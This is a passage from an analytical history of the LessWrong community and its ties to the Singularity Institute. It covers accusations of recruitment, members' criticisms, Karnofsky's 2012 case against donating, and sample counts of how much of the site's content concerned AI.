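Before LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky had publicly written that he hoped to recruit readers. In *Common Interest of Many Causes*, he called the benefit to causes such as the institute a "not-so-hidden agenda" of the site. When the member quoted above wondered about Yudkowsky's motives, another user replied with just a link to this essay.

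Yudkowsky's explanation of his motives was easy to find, but only for someone who thought to look for it. RationalWiki notes that many newcomers after 2010 came from his fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. A reader who arrived that way in 2012 would have had to go back three years to find the explanation, and would have had no particular reason to suspect it existed. Still, hardly any websites explain their founders' motives to each new visitor.

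The most damaging evidence of concealment is a 2012 press report that survives in a footnote to RationalWiki's article. The journalist wrote that Michael Vassar, who had recently stepped down as the institute's president, admitted that it "had learned to hide some of its more radical ideas" and to emphasise rationality instead. The report then quoted Yudkowsky as saying that plenty of people would be interested in thinking skills based on cognitive science without necessarily accepting "the whole 'save humanity' thing".

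The strong word "hide" is the journalist's, not a quotation from Vassar. The report concerns the institute's public image in general and gives no example of anyone hiding anything on LessWrong. Yudkowsky's remark could also innocently mean that people who wanted only the thinking skills should be able to have them. If Vassar did mean that the institute hid its views from people it hoped to recruit later, the gateway charge would be correct about those people. But regular LessWrong readers saw open appeals for the institute, so any concealment there probably could not have lasted long.

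### Small probabilities and vast stakes

One can manipulate people without telling them anything false, by teaching them a way of thinking that makes them easy to influence. Critics have in mind the habit of calculating expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how much is at stake.

Suppose that a donation raises the chance of humanity's survival by one in a trillion, and that ten quadrillion future lives depend on that survival. The expected gain is

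10⁻¹² × 10¹⁶ = 10,000 lives.

These numbers are invented, and any real ones would be nearly as uncertain, since nobody can measure an effect of one in a trillion. But if a sceptical donor cut the probability by a factor of a thousand, the expected benefit would still be ten lives, a bargain for almost any donation. The habit could make the institute's appeal hard to refuse, because ordinary doubt never seems to be enough to justify saying no.

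Readers of the Sequences could learn both this reasoning and the best-known objection to it from Yudkowsky. In a 2007 essay, he described a puzzle he called Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands a small sum and threatens some enormous harm if you refuse. You have no reason to believe the threat, but if the harm is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability seems to favor paying. Yudkowsky thought that a sensible person would not pay and that the theory needed fixing.

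When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in 2011, he told them that some people had argued he did not need to be convinced by the institute's team or its approach, because the project was worthwhile even at an infinitesimal probability of success. He called this a Pascal's Mugging and rejected it. The staff agreed, saying, "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't." So the institute did not officially rely on the argument, though some of its supporters were using it.

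Multiplying has another consequence, which is less convenient for a charity. It came up in August 2010 in the comments on GiveWell's blog. Jonah S. accepted the use of expected value in principle, but argued that in practice one has to be especially vigilant about whether an organisation is making a positive difference at all. The arithmetic bears him out. Let *p* be the chance that a donation saves humanity, *q* the chance that it brings about a disaster which would not otherwise have happened, and *V* the number of lives at stake. The expected gain is then

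(*p* − *q*) × *V*.

If *p* is three in a trillion and *q* is two in a trillion, the donation saves an expected 10,000 lives with the same stakes as before. If *q* is four in a trillion, it loses an expected 10,000 lives. Vast stakes magnify a charity's possible harm as much as its possible good. Harm was not a far-fetched idea in this case, since the institute's staff told Karnofsky that they were wary of releasing knowledge generally useful for building AI because it could work directly against their mission.

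Someone who multiplies carefully therefore has more reason to examine the institute, and LessWrong's readers rewarded a person who did so. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained at length why he would not recommend it. Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered clearly in the institute's writing. RationalWiki's contributors describe the essay as LessWrong's most popular post as of when they wrote. People can applaud a critic and still donate, but readers would be unlikely to vote a long case against donating to the top if the site's habits had made them unable to resist the institute.

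A more plausible worry is that the appeal drew its force from readers' trust in Yudkowsky. One member argued that people on the site were "dazzled by" his mostly admirable writing on the basics of rationality. The member said his extraordinary claims were few by comparison but, if faulty, could outweigh all the good in the rest. RationalWiki raises the same concern about his essays on quantum physics, warning that an uncritical reader will accept his personal views along with the mainstream science.

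An author who explains evidence well has earned some trust, but here the author was mostly explaining established results, and a forecast about AI can go wrong in ways that an account of a known bias cannot. Karnofsky would not extend that trust to forecasts about AI. He told the institute's people that if they really had rare insight and general rationality, they ought to be able to turn it into achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, publications or commercial products.

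The length of the Sequences may have helped too. RationalWiki notes that they are longer than *The Lord of the Rings*. When the critic XiXiDu questioned the institute's claims, someone writing on its behalf first asked whether he had read them. The question is reasonable, but it makes disagreeing harder than agreeing, since donors aren't asked whether they have finished the essays. The amount of reading could also put donors off. One member said that if he had to catch up on his formal education and then read all of LessWrong before judging, he might as well give the institute nothing for the next five years.

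A member who left the site made a broader complaint in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*. They feared that the approach LessWrong had taken from the Sequences might do more harm than good, and they blamed "the process itself" for members' behaviour rather than the selection of people who joined. Supporting that claim would require comparing members with similar people who had never read the essays, which nobody appears to have done. The complaint did not extend to the community's interest in effective altruism, which the member praised.

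### From reader to supporter

Some readers did give money or work to the institute. The staff told Karnofsky that their fellows programme, which brought in interesting people for a few months, had almost paid for itself in donations. In *Call for new SIAI visiting fellows*, a notice on LessWrong, a reader called Yorick asked how to become useful. The reply gave Anna Salamon's address at the institute and urged him to write, saying that people seem to make much better decisions about reducing existential risk when they talk to others. That may well be true, but the reply also moved the decision from a public forum, where a critic could have answered, to a private conversation with the recruiter. It did include some general advice for other readers.

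The institute was choosy about whom it took. A commenter on the same notice complained that one of the institute's documents came across as "only the cool kids can play with us". *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, part of a series on how to reduce AI risk, gave the strategy as "attracting and creating" people who were trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working and highly capable. Like Muehlhauser's "locating/creating", this phrase does not distinguish selecting such people from producing them through teaching or persuasion. The institute had little need to know which was happening as long as good people arrived.

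According to RationalWiki, most of LessWrong's original users came from communities interested in transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. If so, many of them had probably heard of superintelligent AI before they read about cognitive bias, and the essays on rationality can't have introduced them to the cause. Even if a reader later donated, the essays may not have been the reason.

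The institute also persuaded people who tested its arguments for themselves. According to its staff, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas. He found none and became a donor. His search suggests that he was not tricked, though several days of asking around is not a thorough test. Karnofsky accepted many of the same ideas but declined to endorse the charity.

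A defender can add that good reasoning may lead people to the cause. Most people who finish medical school believe in vaccination, but few would call medical school a gateway to the vaccination cause, because they think the belief is true and the training helps students see why. When the suspicious member asked about Yudkowsky's motives, one user replied that work on machine intelligence probably was the most important way to influence the future of civilisation, so such beliefs did not seem "far out". A critic who thinks the danger is imaginary will see the same readers as indoctrinated. The two disagree about AI itself, so counting how many readers took up the cause will not settle their dispute.

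### Yudkowsky's rule against picking a side first

How Yudkowsky taught is a better test of the charge than how many people he convinced, and he gave a standard for judging it in his interview with Baez. Asked for the key principles of better thinking, he chose the difference between rationality and rationalisation. He imagined two boxes, one containing a diamond, with signs that give imperfect clues. A person who adds up the signs and only then writes down a probability for Box A is being rational. A clever salesman hired by the owner of Box A instead starts by writing at the bottom of the page that the diamond is in Box A, then fills the space above with arguments. The bottom line was already right or wrong when he wrote it, and his arguments can't change that. "Rationality isn't something you can use to argue for a side you already picked", Yudkowsky concluded.

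By 2009 he had picked his side on AI. If the rule barred anyone with a settled opinion from teaching reasoning, it would condemn his whole project and nearly every other teacher's. But teaching people to read the signs is different from arguing for Box A. An owner who sincerely believes the diamond is in his box could teach sign-reading honestly, and would have every reason to, since he expects good readers to choose his box.

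The teacher would break the rule if he taught only the signs that helped his case. If there are ten signs of equal strength, five pointing to each box and each doubling the odds for its box, someone who reads all ten should think the boxes equally likely. A pupil who learns only the five that favour Box A will put the odds on Box A at 2⁵, or 32 to 1, although every lesson was accurate. But a pupil who also knows that there are ten signs, and that the teacher would have shown every one that helped his case, can work out that the other five must point to Box B and return to even odds.

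This is why it matters that Yudkowsky disclosed his motive. Readers who knew of it could allow for what he might have left out, and were less likely to mistake his selection for all the evidence. Readers could also find some of the missing evidence nearby. Hanson had argued the other side on the same blog, anyone could object in the comments, and Karnofsky's criticism was available after 2012.

The rule is a stronger objection to judging the teaching by whether pupils reach the right conclusion. Muehlhauser came close to this when he measured the community's readiness by how many people could see that value is fragile. The member who suspected Yudkowsky's motives did it outright. The member wrote that if someone read all of LessWrong, wished to benefit humanity and still did not conclude that supporting the institute was the best way to do it, either the reader lacked the intelligence to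 understand or the site had failed to convey its most important message. The member did not mention the possibility that the reader had understood everything and the institute was wrong.

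## Members who rejected the AI focus

Some people read a great deal of LessWrong and wished humanity well but did not support the institute. They had little else in common. Alexander Kruel was one of the institute's most persistent critics but also donated to it. Patri Friedman barely mentioned AI and complained that the site wasted its readers' time. Another member had no objection to the institute but thought that it and the site should separate.

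Others had come to LessWrong for something else. When Karnofsky published his case against donating to the institute in May 2012, one reader replied that they came mostly for the cognitive science and philosophy and had never formed a coherent opinion of it. Another had last given to a malaria charity that GiveWell recommended, and planned to keep following GiveWell's advice. Readers like these had little reason to write posts about the institute, so the published dissent probably comes from people who felt more strongly than most.

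### Independence from the institute

In early 2011 a member who was probably David Gerard, a longtime Wikipedia volunteer, commented under Yudkowsky's two-year-old essay about recruiting rationalists. He wrote that the essay was why LessWrong had to separate from the institute. He did not mind posts about the institute, which he compared to the banners on Wikipedia. But he thought the site's line about refining the art of human rationality was an "ABSOLUTELY KILLER mission statement", and that every contributor should live by it. He had said the same to Anna Salamon at a recent London meetup. He acknowledged that he might be seeing a familiar pattern where there was none, and that the split could wait.

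He didn't spell out his reasons, but a good case is easy to make. LessWrong taught people to judge claims, and the institute's claims were among those they judged most often. If a carmaker owned a magazine that tested cars, readers couldn't tell honest praise from loyalty, even if the owner never interfered. This would hurt the carmaker too, since a good review in its own magazine would convince few people. If LessWrong had been independent and most of its members had still backed the institute, their support would have been more convincing than any endorsement the institute could arrange for itself.

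Some people, however, supported the institute because of the site. Under Karnofsky's post, one commenter, who thought more highly of the institute's arguments than Karnofsky did, wrote that they wanted people to fund it mainly because they liked what it produced, including the Sequences, the rationality camps, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story and LessWrong itself. Another felt much the same and was pleased that a new spin-off would let them pay for the rationality work directly. The gateway charge was that readers came for rationality and ended up supporting AI work, but these two were willing to fund an AI charity to get more of the rationality work they had come for.

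Some members also complained about the site's subject matter. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post by a member called multifoliaterose, one reader described a slightly disturbing feeling that too little of the newer material was about rationality, and that posts kept returning to cryonics, AI, evolutionary psychology and puzzles about agents who can predict your choices. Someone replied that these topics were good training, because people tend to dismiss absurd-sounding ideas without examining them, and part of the site's mission was to correct this habit. Members were still complaining in 2022 about how much of the site's content was about AI.

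The first reader sensibly answered that anyone teaching people not to trust their sense of the absurd should use absurd-sounding ideas backed by plenty of data, rather than predictions about the Singularity, because an exercise is of little use if nobody knows the right answer. The other commenter agreed. Both could have had what they wanted without a change in the site's ownership, and an independent LessWrong could still have discussed AI every day.

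### Practical self-improvement

Friedman, who was known for promoting new states at sea, made a different criticism in *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* (2010). He argued that LessWrong was failing at instrumental rationality, which the site defined as acting effectively on one's goals. For most people, he wrote, the hard part is making themselves do what they have decided is most useful when something more entertaining is at hand, and they can improve at this only by practising it. LessWrong instead offered a stream of short, entertaining posts of just the sort to distract people who like thinking about rationality. Worse, its readers counted the time as self-improvement and so felt less need to do anything harder. He compared this to buying a couch to get fit because one sometimes watches sport on it. He thought Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story did no such harm, because everybody knew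 that reading it was entertainment.

He wanted something more like a martial arts school, where people would meet in local groups to practise particular skills under paid instructors. They would start from the best existing self-help books instead of inventing their own theories. He drew on research into how people become experts, which finds that useful practice takes effort, often follows a coach's plan and is not especially enjoyable.

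His evidence was thin, drawn largely from his own experience and that of friends he had asked, and he admitted that he had not built a solid argument. He said this was deliberate, because clever people already talked too much and acted too little. That may be so, but it also excused him from showing that LessWrong's readers got less done than they would have without the site, when they might have spent the time on some other website.

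Several commenters told Friedman that they read LessWrong for fun, or to learn about biases and existential risk, and had never expected it to make them more productive. He conceded that the site was probably good for them, but warned that many opiate addictions begin with a legitimate prescription. His concession implies that LessWrong served readers who wanted to understand threats to humanity, such as AI, but not those who wanted to stop procrastinating. Friedman thought that helping the world was a minor part of most people's goals and that the site therefore served the smaller need. Yudkowsky came close to accepting this when he later regretted having written for big problems and not for everyday life.

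Members responded well to criticism. Shortly before, Salamon had written a post on why people are bad at pursuing their goals, which entered the site's all-time top ten within a couple of days. Friedman commented that the community seemed to prefer the fun of debating biases to the boring work of correcting them, and his comment soon had the highest score on the page. But upvoting a call to practise is much easier than practising, which takes years. In 2015 another member published much the same criticism of the site, having written most of it before coming across Friedman's.

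### Kruel and the castle in the air

Kruel, the critic who posted as XiXiDu, asked in August 2010 how the institute's supporters knew that they were right. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, he described a complicated framework of estimates that reinforced one another but had no firm foundation, which in German he would call a castle in the air. He pointed out that an argument can be consistent and still be fiction, and that people were giving considerable sums even though the institute's argument had not been peer reviewed or examined by any outside body. He also asked why, if the danger was so clear, thinkers such as Robin Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were not using all their influence to warn the world.

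In the comments he compared this to somebody arguing that a new particle collider might destroy the universe. He would ask what experts with no connection to that person thought, and would not be satisfied to hear that the person had a lot of good arguments.

Another member put the problem in terms of probability, asking whether each link in the institute's chain of reasoning was so certain that their product was still close to 1. Suppose that the chain has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right given the ones before. The whole chain then has a probability of

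0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Yudkowsky's answer to Kruel was that the conclusion did not depend on one chain. Many separate lines of reasoning led to a sudden intelligence explosion, and any of them would do. With three independent chains like the one above, the probability that at least one holds is

1 − (1 − 0.33)³ ≈ 0.70.

Arguments that share a step are not independent, and their conclusion can't be more probable than a step they all need. Kruel doubted one such step, the claim that superhuman AI was likely. He thought that everything else depended on this claim and that its supporters had not yet produced enough evidence to build a movement on it. Even someone who accepted the conclusion would have to accept further claims before donating, such as that the Singularity Institute could do something about the danger.

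Yudkowsky replied to Kruel's post point by point. He argued that suspending judgment is not a realistic policy, so a person who is unsure should put a probability on the doubt and give to whatever has the highest expected value. He thought the lack of peer review showed little, because scientists would gain no prestige from reviewing long arguments by outsiders. He also said that good reasoning was rare and that Kruel did not seem to have read enough to judge. His advice on donating was sensible for a convinced supporter but did not address Kruel's question of why he should be convinced: anyone who found giving hard could start with a recurring payment too small to hurt, and think about giving more once they had stopped noticing it.

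Others gave better answers. One explained the experts' silence by citing the philosopher David Chalmers, who put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat more than one half and thought an intelligence explosion would quite likely follow. Chalmers had not spoken publicly about this until the organisers of the institute's annual conference invited him, and he reported that the subject carried a stigma because of its links with science fiction and the early failures of AI. The experts' silence was therefore weaker evidence of disbelief than Kruel supposed. Another member pointed to programs that already outdid people in narrow fields, such as the chess program Rybka, whose rating of 3265 exceeded Garry Kasparov's peak of 2851. A third replied with the example of a program that translates and speeds up other programs. Running it on its own code makes it somewhat faster but does not cause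 an explosion.

Rain, a supporter in the thread who had covered more than 3 per cent of the institute's operating costs that year, thought it would very probably fail and supported it as "what's left after a long process of elimination". Kruel was also giving money. He said that he knew the arguments and was repeating objections from academics he had tried to interest in the site. The academics had skimmed it and found it internally consistent but lacking references.

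Kruel was right on this point, and the institute later said so. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser admitted that until September 2011 anyone who wanted the basics of AI risk in plain language had to read either the Sequences, which ran to more than a million words, or an academic book chapter. Kruel asked too much when he wanted something like experimental proof, because, as one member told him, nobody could yet observe an intelligence greater than our own. But he could reasonably expect an organisation that asked for donations to set out its premises and estimates in one place.

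### Harm to the cause

Kruel doubted that the danger was real enough to act on, but multifoliaterose thought it was real and feared that the institute was making it worse. He was a graduate student in pure mathematics who wished his colleagues took existential risk more seriously. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, he reported that most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible and had become less willing to think about existential risk because of him.

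He thought the trouble lay in statements that seemed to claim enormous importance for the speaker. Yudkowsky had once said that if a meteorite hit him, a colleague's job would be to recognise another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up. Even if such claims were true, outsiders could not check them and would suspect a bid for status. He therefore believed that giving to the institute did more harm than good. He recommended that donors withhold their money and tell the institute they would release it once its staff were more careful about what they said.

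The student had already put this to Michael Vassar, the institute's president. He understood Vassar to think that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be of much use anyway, though he warned that he might have misunderstood. If that was Vassar's view, it was a strange one for a charity that needed mathematicians, since the remarks were putting off young mathematicians. Carl Shulman, another participant, gave a stronger reply. He accepted that the institute had done some damage to the idea's reputation but thought its overall effect was positive. Neither side could measure that effect. The student was judging from the people he had met, while Shulman was also counting people who had first heard of existential risk from the institute.

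One newcomer thought the post was, if anything, an understatement. This reader had read much of the Sequences, distrusted official opinion and had come to take the risks more seriously, and so should have been easy to win over. But the newcomer kept seeing "red flags" on the site, the worst of which was the recent treatment of a user called Roko. Yudkowsky had banned Roko's post about how future superintelligences might blackmail people, saying it could give readers nightmares and even give such machines a motive to carry out the threat. Roko then deleted his other posts and left.

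Over the next week, multifoliaterose published three more posts on related themes, which have 40, 28 and 20 points in the archive. In 2014 he added a note to the first one, saying he still thought his concerns had been legitimate, but that he had based them on a somewhat unrepresentative picture and given them too much weight. He also wrote that they did not apply to MIRI as it was in 2014.

### Karnofsky's case against donating

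Karnofsky, who was not a member in the ordinary sense, wrote on the GiveWell blog in June 2010 that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the institute was a good place to donate. After two years of conversations with its supporters, he explained why in a post published only on LessWrong, because he believed everyone interested would see it there. Kruel and others commented on a draft of the post.

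Karnofsky had three objections to the institute's theory. First, he thought a superintelligence built to pursue a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, since complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can take it or not. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the result. He saw no reason why a very capable AI could not work as a tool, which people could then use to help make agents safe. His third objection was that the future would probably turn out so differently from what the institute expected that its distinction between Friendly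 and unfriendly goals would not matter. He put the probability of that above 90 per cent as well.

Muehlhauser answered at length in July, after Yudkowsky had written a separate reply about tools. He pointed out that the first objection depends on the second, because if there is no safer alternative, the difficulty of building Friendly AI is a reason to work harder on it. He did not think tools were a safe alternative. Designing one would take the same expertise, and even if the first six teams to build a powerful AI kept to tools, the seventh might build an agent because agents are more useful.

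A system administrator had made this last point in the comments on Karnofsky's post, saying that when he had a program that reliably gave the right answer, he let it act on the answer with as little human input as possible so that it would stop bothering him. Another commenter noted that a tool could also be dangerous if its plans were too complicated for the people following them to understand. These replies cast doubt on whether people would keep a useful tool from acting on its own, though they do not show that tools are as dangerous as agents.

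Karnofsky's remaining criticisms were about the organisation, and one concerned the purpose of LessWrong. The institute said that it existed to make AI safe, yet its core staff seemed to spend more of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. The only justification he could think of was that better reasoning among the public would eventually bring the institute more and better supporters. But he objected that this assumed the institute's views came from superior rationality, which nobody was testing. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he did not think they were evidence of superior rationality, just as enjoyable essays about good basketball players would not show that their author could play basketball.

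In his July reply, Muehlhauser accepted the justification. He wrote that an AI research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a large enough pool of clever, altruistic people to find exceptional mathematicians among them. To get both, the institute had concentrated on building a movement, and he named LessWrong as an example. He had reason to describe the blogging as strategy, as he had in his 2013 comment to Fox, but here he was replying for the institute to the best-known criticism it had received, and addressing that critic's readers.

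### What the institute conceded and changed

The institute conceded the most on management. Karnofsky had complained about the theft of $118,803 in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Muehlhauser said two former employees had taken the money, and the institute had won judgments against both and recovered several thousand dollars so far. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it lacked impressive endorsements, which it had not tried very hard to get. He also thought its people, himself included, had often overestimated their rationality.

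Under Karnofsky's post he listed what had changed since September 2011, when the institute hired him:

| | Before September 2011 | May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | No strategic plan | A plan approved by the board |
| Donor records | None, or a badly broken database | A comprehensive database |
| Reports to the public | Very little | Monthly progress reports |
| Bank accounts | Little monitoring | Three or four people checking regularly |
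| Research problems | No list | A long list with references |

All these changes came before the post, so it can't have caused them. Karnofsky may have had some influence, since he had raised some of his complaints with the staff in February 2011, but Muehlhauser gave a more mundane explanation. He said he had read what experts recommended, consulted people who had solved the same problems, and followed their advice. Much of that advice was in a beginner's handbook for charities. When he phoned the institute's own advisers, most said nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice before.

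Yudkowsky objected that the improvements could not have happened without more money. Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, publicly disagreed. He wrote that many of them had cost almost nothing and that the list of research problems had taken him 16 hours. The institute was known for teaching people to think clearly, but he said it had lacked "general rationality". He added that when he began as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. A commenter with experience of other charities thought his criticism was too harsh, because small groups run by enthusiasts commonly take years to learn such things.

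The institute did not accept Karnofsky's argument about tool AI, or his advice that donors would help its mission more by withholding their money. By October 2013, when Open Philanthropy recorded a conversation between the two sides, Yudkowsky's next task was to write up open problems in Friendly AI, and the staff were organising research workshops. This was closer to the work Karnofsky had said was missing, although the staff still planned to do fundraising and "community building stuff". The institute's concessions did not cover how it used LessWrong.

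### How members received criticism

The response to Karnofsky's post showed that LessWrong was more than a mouthpiece for the institute. The post became the most highly voted in the site's history, and a commenter, apparently Muehlhauser, pointed out that it had beaten anything by Yudkowsky or himself. He said he would now laugh harder than ever at people who called LessWrong a cult that suppressed dissent. Yudkowsky had upvoted the post as soon as he saw it. He had also planned to promote it to the front page, but he found it already there and was not sure whether he or someone else had promoted it.

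However, the votes don't show that readers agreed with Karnofsky, because members were rewarding him for careful criticism. One supporter called his post incredible and said it warmed their heart, then advised people to keep donating. Another commenter praised it to encourage that kind of discussion.

One commenter noted that members had already made many of Karnofsky's criticisms, and that he had quoted one of them in his first objection. Yet Yudkowsky's first response gave at least some readers the impression that he had taken only two critics seriously in the institute's history, including Karnofsky. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had commented on Karnofsky's draft, suggested that the institute's writing was partly to blame, since it is hard to object precisely to a vague claim. Muehlhauser agreed. A critic in Kruel's position therefore had to work out what the institute meant before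 he could disagree with it, and might then be told that he had misunderstood.

Disagreeing with Yudkowsky also took some courage. In the same discussion, he misremembered whether he had banned Roko's post, and Wei Dai corrected him by quoting Yudkowsky's own words. Another user admitted remembering those words but having "chickened out" of mentioning them. Yudkowsky thanked Wei Dai and withdrew his claim. One member said they had turned down an invitation to become a research associate at the institute partly because they would have felt less free to support or criticise it in public. Elsewhere on the site, someone compared two comments that were about equally rude, one scored +10 and the other -7, and suspected that users forgave rudeness more easily when they agreed with the rest of the comment.

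Critics could still earn a lot of karma. Kruel said his had once passed 5,700, although a user with 18,000 told him that anyone could collect thousands of points by writing many grammatical comments. Users argued with him at length, and the thread under his 2010 post reached 633 comments.

Those 633 comments also added to the discussion of the institute on LessWrong, and critics who thought the site paid it too much attention could hardly say so without doing the same. Karnofsky published his review there because the institute's supporters were there, and members would not have made it their favourite post if they had not cared about the charity. The arguments of August 2010 did not end fundraising on the site either. In late December, somebody linked to Kruel's post in a comment on a new post about a $125,000 challenge to raise money for the institute.

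## How much of the site was about AI

People who argued about whether LessWrong had too much AI content relied mostly on impressions. Nobody seems to have published a count of its posts by subject for 2009 to 2013. Said Achmiz (2018), in *History of LessWrong*, plotted posts per month, comments per post and the 100 most prolific authors, but did not break these down by topic. The site's archives preserve titles and dates, so a researcher could sort a sample by hand.

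### Sorting the titles

The table below counts a title as AI if it mentions artificial intelligence, the Singularity, the institute or a technical term from the field, such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reasoning machine. A title counts as rationality if it concerns evidence, belief, bias, decisions or self-control. Reruns of Yudkowsky's essays on those subjects also count as rationality. Everything else is "other", including meetups, ethics, cryonics and site business.

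| Sample | Titles | AI or the institute | Rationality | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 63 | 1 (2%) | 30 (48%) | 32 (51%) |
| 5–11 December 2011 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 14 (28%) | 26 (52%) |
| 5–11 May 2012 | 50 | 9 (18%) | 15 (30%) | 26 (52%) |

The titles for May 2009 come from a chronological list on LessWrong's old wiki and the archive's entries for LessWrong from 28 to 30 May. May was the first month after the moratorium, so anyone who had been waiting to write about AI could do so, but only Roko did, in a post with Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, in its title. The institute's call for volunteers and interns appeared in late April, just outside the sample.

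By the end of 2011, about a fifth of the titles were about AI. LessWrong's December week included a video in which Muehlhauser answered questions about the institute, two posts on AIXI, and a request for help with a comic book about the Singularity. There were still more posts about rationality than about AI, but the gap was much smaller than in 2009.

The line between rationality and "other" is loose, and a second person sorting the same titles might move half a dozen. The AI category is firmer. Including a paper by Bostrom on existential risk and a post about uploads (human minds copied onto computers) would raise the December figure from 10 to 12. Sorting by title can also miss institute business. The rule puts Muehlhauser's June 2012 post "Reaching young math/compsci talent" under "other", although he ran the institute, which badly wanted such people.

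Fifty posts is a small sample. Even if the December week were a random draw from the period, the margin of error on its 20% would be about

2 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points either way. The share also varied over time. Of 22 titles from scattered days in June 2011, in the archives of LessWrong and GreaterWrong, only one is about AI. The samples leave out 2010 altogether, when Kruel and multifoliaterose published their criticisms and the share may have been higher. It would be reasonable to say that AI made up somewhere between a tenth and three tenths of posts in late 2011 and early 2012, but not to be more precise than that.

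Posts about AI also did not always support the institute. In December 2011 Kruel, who had wanted to hear from outside experts, was publishing interviews on the risks of AI, including one with Richard Carrier, listed in LessWrong's archive for the 13th, and one with Michael Littman six days later. In the May 2012 sample, six of the nine AI posts were Karnofsky's case against donating to the institute or threads that another member had opened to discuss parts of it. A count of only the posts that promoted the institute or its cause would be much lower.

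### Posts, comments and votes

The same two weeks give different answers when one counts comments or karma points.

| AI's share of | 5–11 December 2011 | 5–11 May 2012 | The same May week without Karnofsky's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10 of 50 (20%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 8 of 49 (16%) |
| Comments | 355 of 1,674 (21%) | 1,491 of 2,544 (59%) | 214 of 1,267 (17%) |
| Points | 167 of 885 (19%) | 383 of 879 (44%) | 67 of 563 (12%) |

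In December the three measures agree closely. In May, according to LessWrong's archive, AI accounted for less than a fifth of the posts but well over half of the comments. Karnofsky's post alone drew 1,277 comments, half of the week's total, while eight meetup notices drew seven comments between them. The week's posts covered a range of subjects, but most of the discussion was an argument about the Singularity Institute.

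Comments are probably the better guide to where members spent their effort, but one large thread can dominate the total. Subjects other than AI also produced such threads. In November 2012, a post in a series about women on LessWrong drew 1,261 comments, almost as many as Karnofsky's, and Yudkowsky's essay "By Which It May Be Judged" drew 941 the following month. Both appear in LessWrong's ranking of that year's posts by score. A sample of comments from the week either one appeared would have made a different subject look dominant.

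The front page is harder to measure because the archive's lists do not mark which posts editors promoted. A casual visitor's impression could therefore have differed from all three measures.

AI also came up in posts on other subjects. During the moratorium, members published "Counterfactual Mugging", "Precommitting to paying Omega" and several posts on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when somebody has already predicted your choice. These puzzles usually feature a superintelligence called Omega. They belong to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, which also interested the institute's researchers because they wanted to know how to build such an agent. In a comment on Achmiz's statistics, one reader remembered the old decision theory posts getting far more comments than AI safety posts were getting in 2018. Counting all the decision theory posts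 as AI would make the early site look more devoted to AI, but it would mean treating a branch of philosophy as part of the institute's programme.

### The surge of 2022

Better figures exist for the later site because its moderators began to label posts by subject. According to LessWrong's *The Core Tags*, they decide which of a few broad, mostly non-overlapping labels apply to each post, such as Rationality, AI and World Modeling (posts that describe how the world works). Before these labels existed, the team had hurriedly introduced a single tag to help readers manage posts about Covid-19, which made up half of new posts by mid-March 2020 (*[Site Meta] Feature Update*).

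In *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, Raymond Arnold (2022) reported that no core tag had exceeded 30% of posts during 2021. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply, and much of the time the front page was almost entirely about AI. AI's share was even higher among posts with better scores. The number of posts on other subjects stayed roughly constant, so members were still writing about rationality, but their posts had become harder to find.

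Arnold, who worked on the site, attributed the surge to several things happening at about the same time. Yudkowsky had published two very pessimistic posts about humanity's chances, and two impressive AI systems had appeared, the language model PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2. Programmes to recruit safety researchers were also beginning to produce people who worked on the subject full time. This last explanation is supported by a comment from a student who had posted about AI safety six times in six months, after a single post in the previous four years. The student attributed the increase to new funding and internships rather than to a change of mind about AI.

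He thought AI might well be the most important problem in the world, but he had two worries. LessWrong had benefited from many kinds of people thinking about many kinds of things, and newcomers with something else to offer might leave if they saw only AI. He also thought AI in particular needed rationality, because nobody yet knew how to solve it and most discussion of it elsewhere was confused. His second worry resembles Yudkowsky's reasoning for the moratorium.

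Some readers confirmed the first worry. One, who lived in a rural area and had no technical background, said that talk of AI caused them severe anxiety. They had hidden the AI tag, but so much still got through that they were close to blocking the whole site. Another had given AI posts the largest available penalty, then hidden them, and was now labelling by hand any that still appeared, so that they would be hidden too. A third, who followed the site through a feed reader and skipped nearly everything, described LessWrong as a site about AI alignment "that offers some rationality content as an afterthought". A fourth felt inhibited about posting on other subjects because nobody else seemed to be doing it, which suggests that a surge in AI posts can sustain itself.

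These readers chose to comment, so their comments do not show how common their feelings were. Others wanted the opposite. One member who had been there since the beginning came almost entirely for the AI posts, and another was annoyed at having to scroll past posts on other topics.

One commenter had analysed six months of posts and found that only about 25% were related to AI. The figure is hard to reconcile with Arnold's description, and the commenter did not explain what counted as related. But if the figure is roughly right, people were complaining that AI had taken over when its share of posts was not far above that of December 2011. Members who complained about AI in the early years may therefore have been describing their experience accurately, even though most posts were about something else.

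### The site's response

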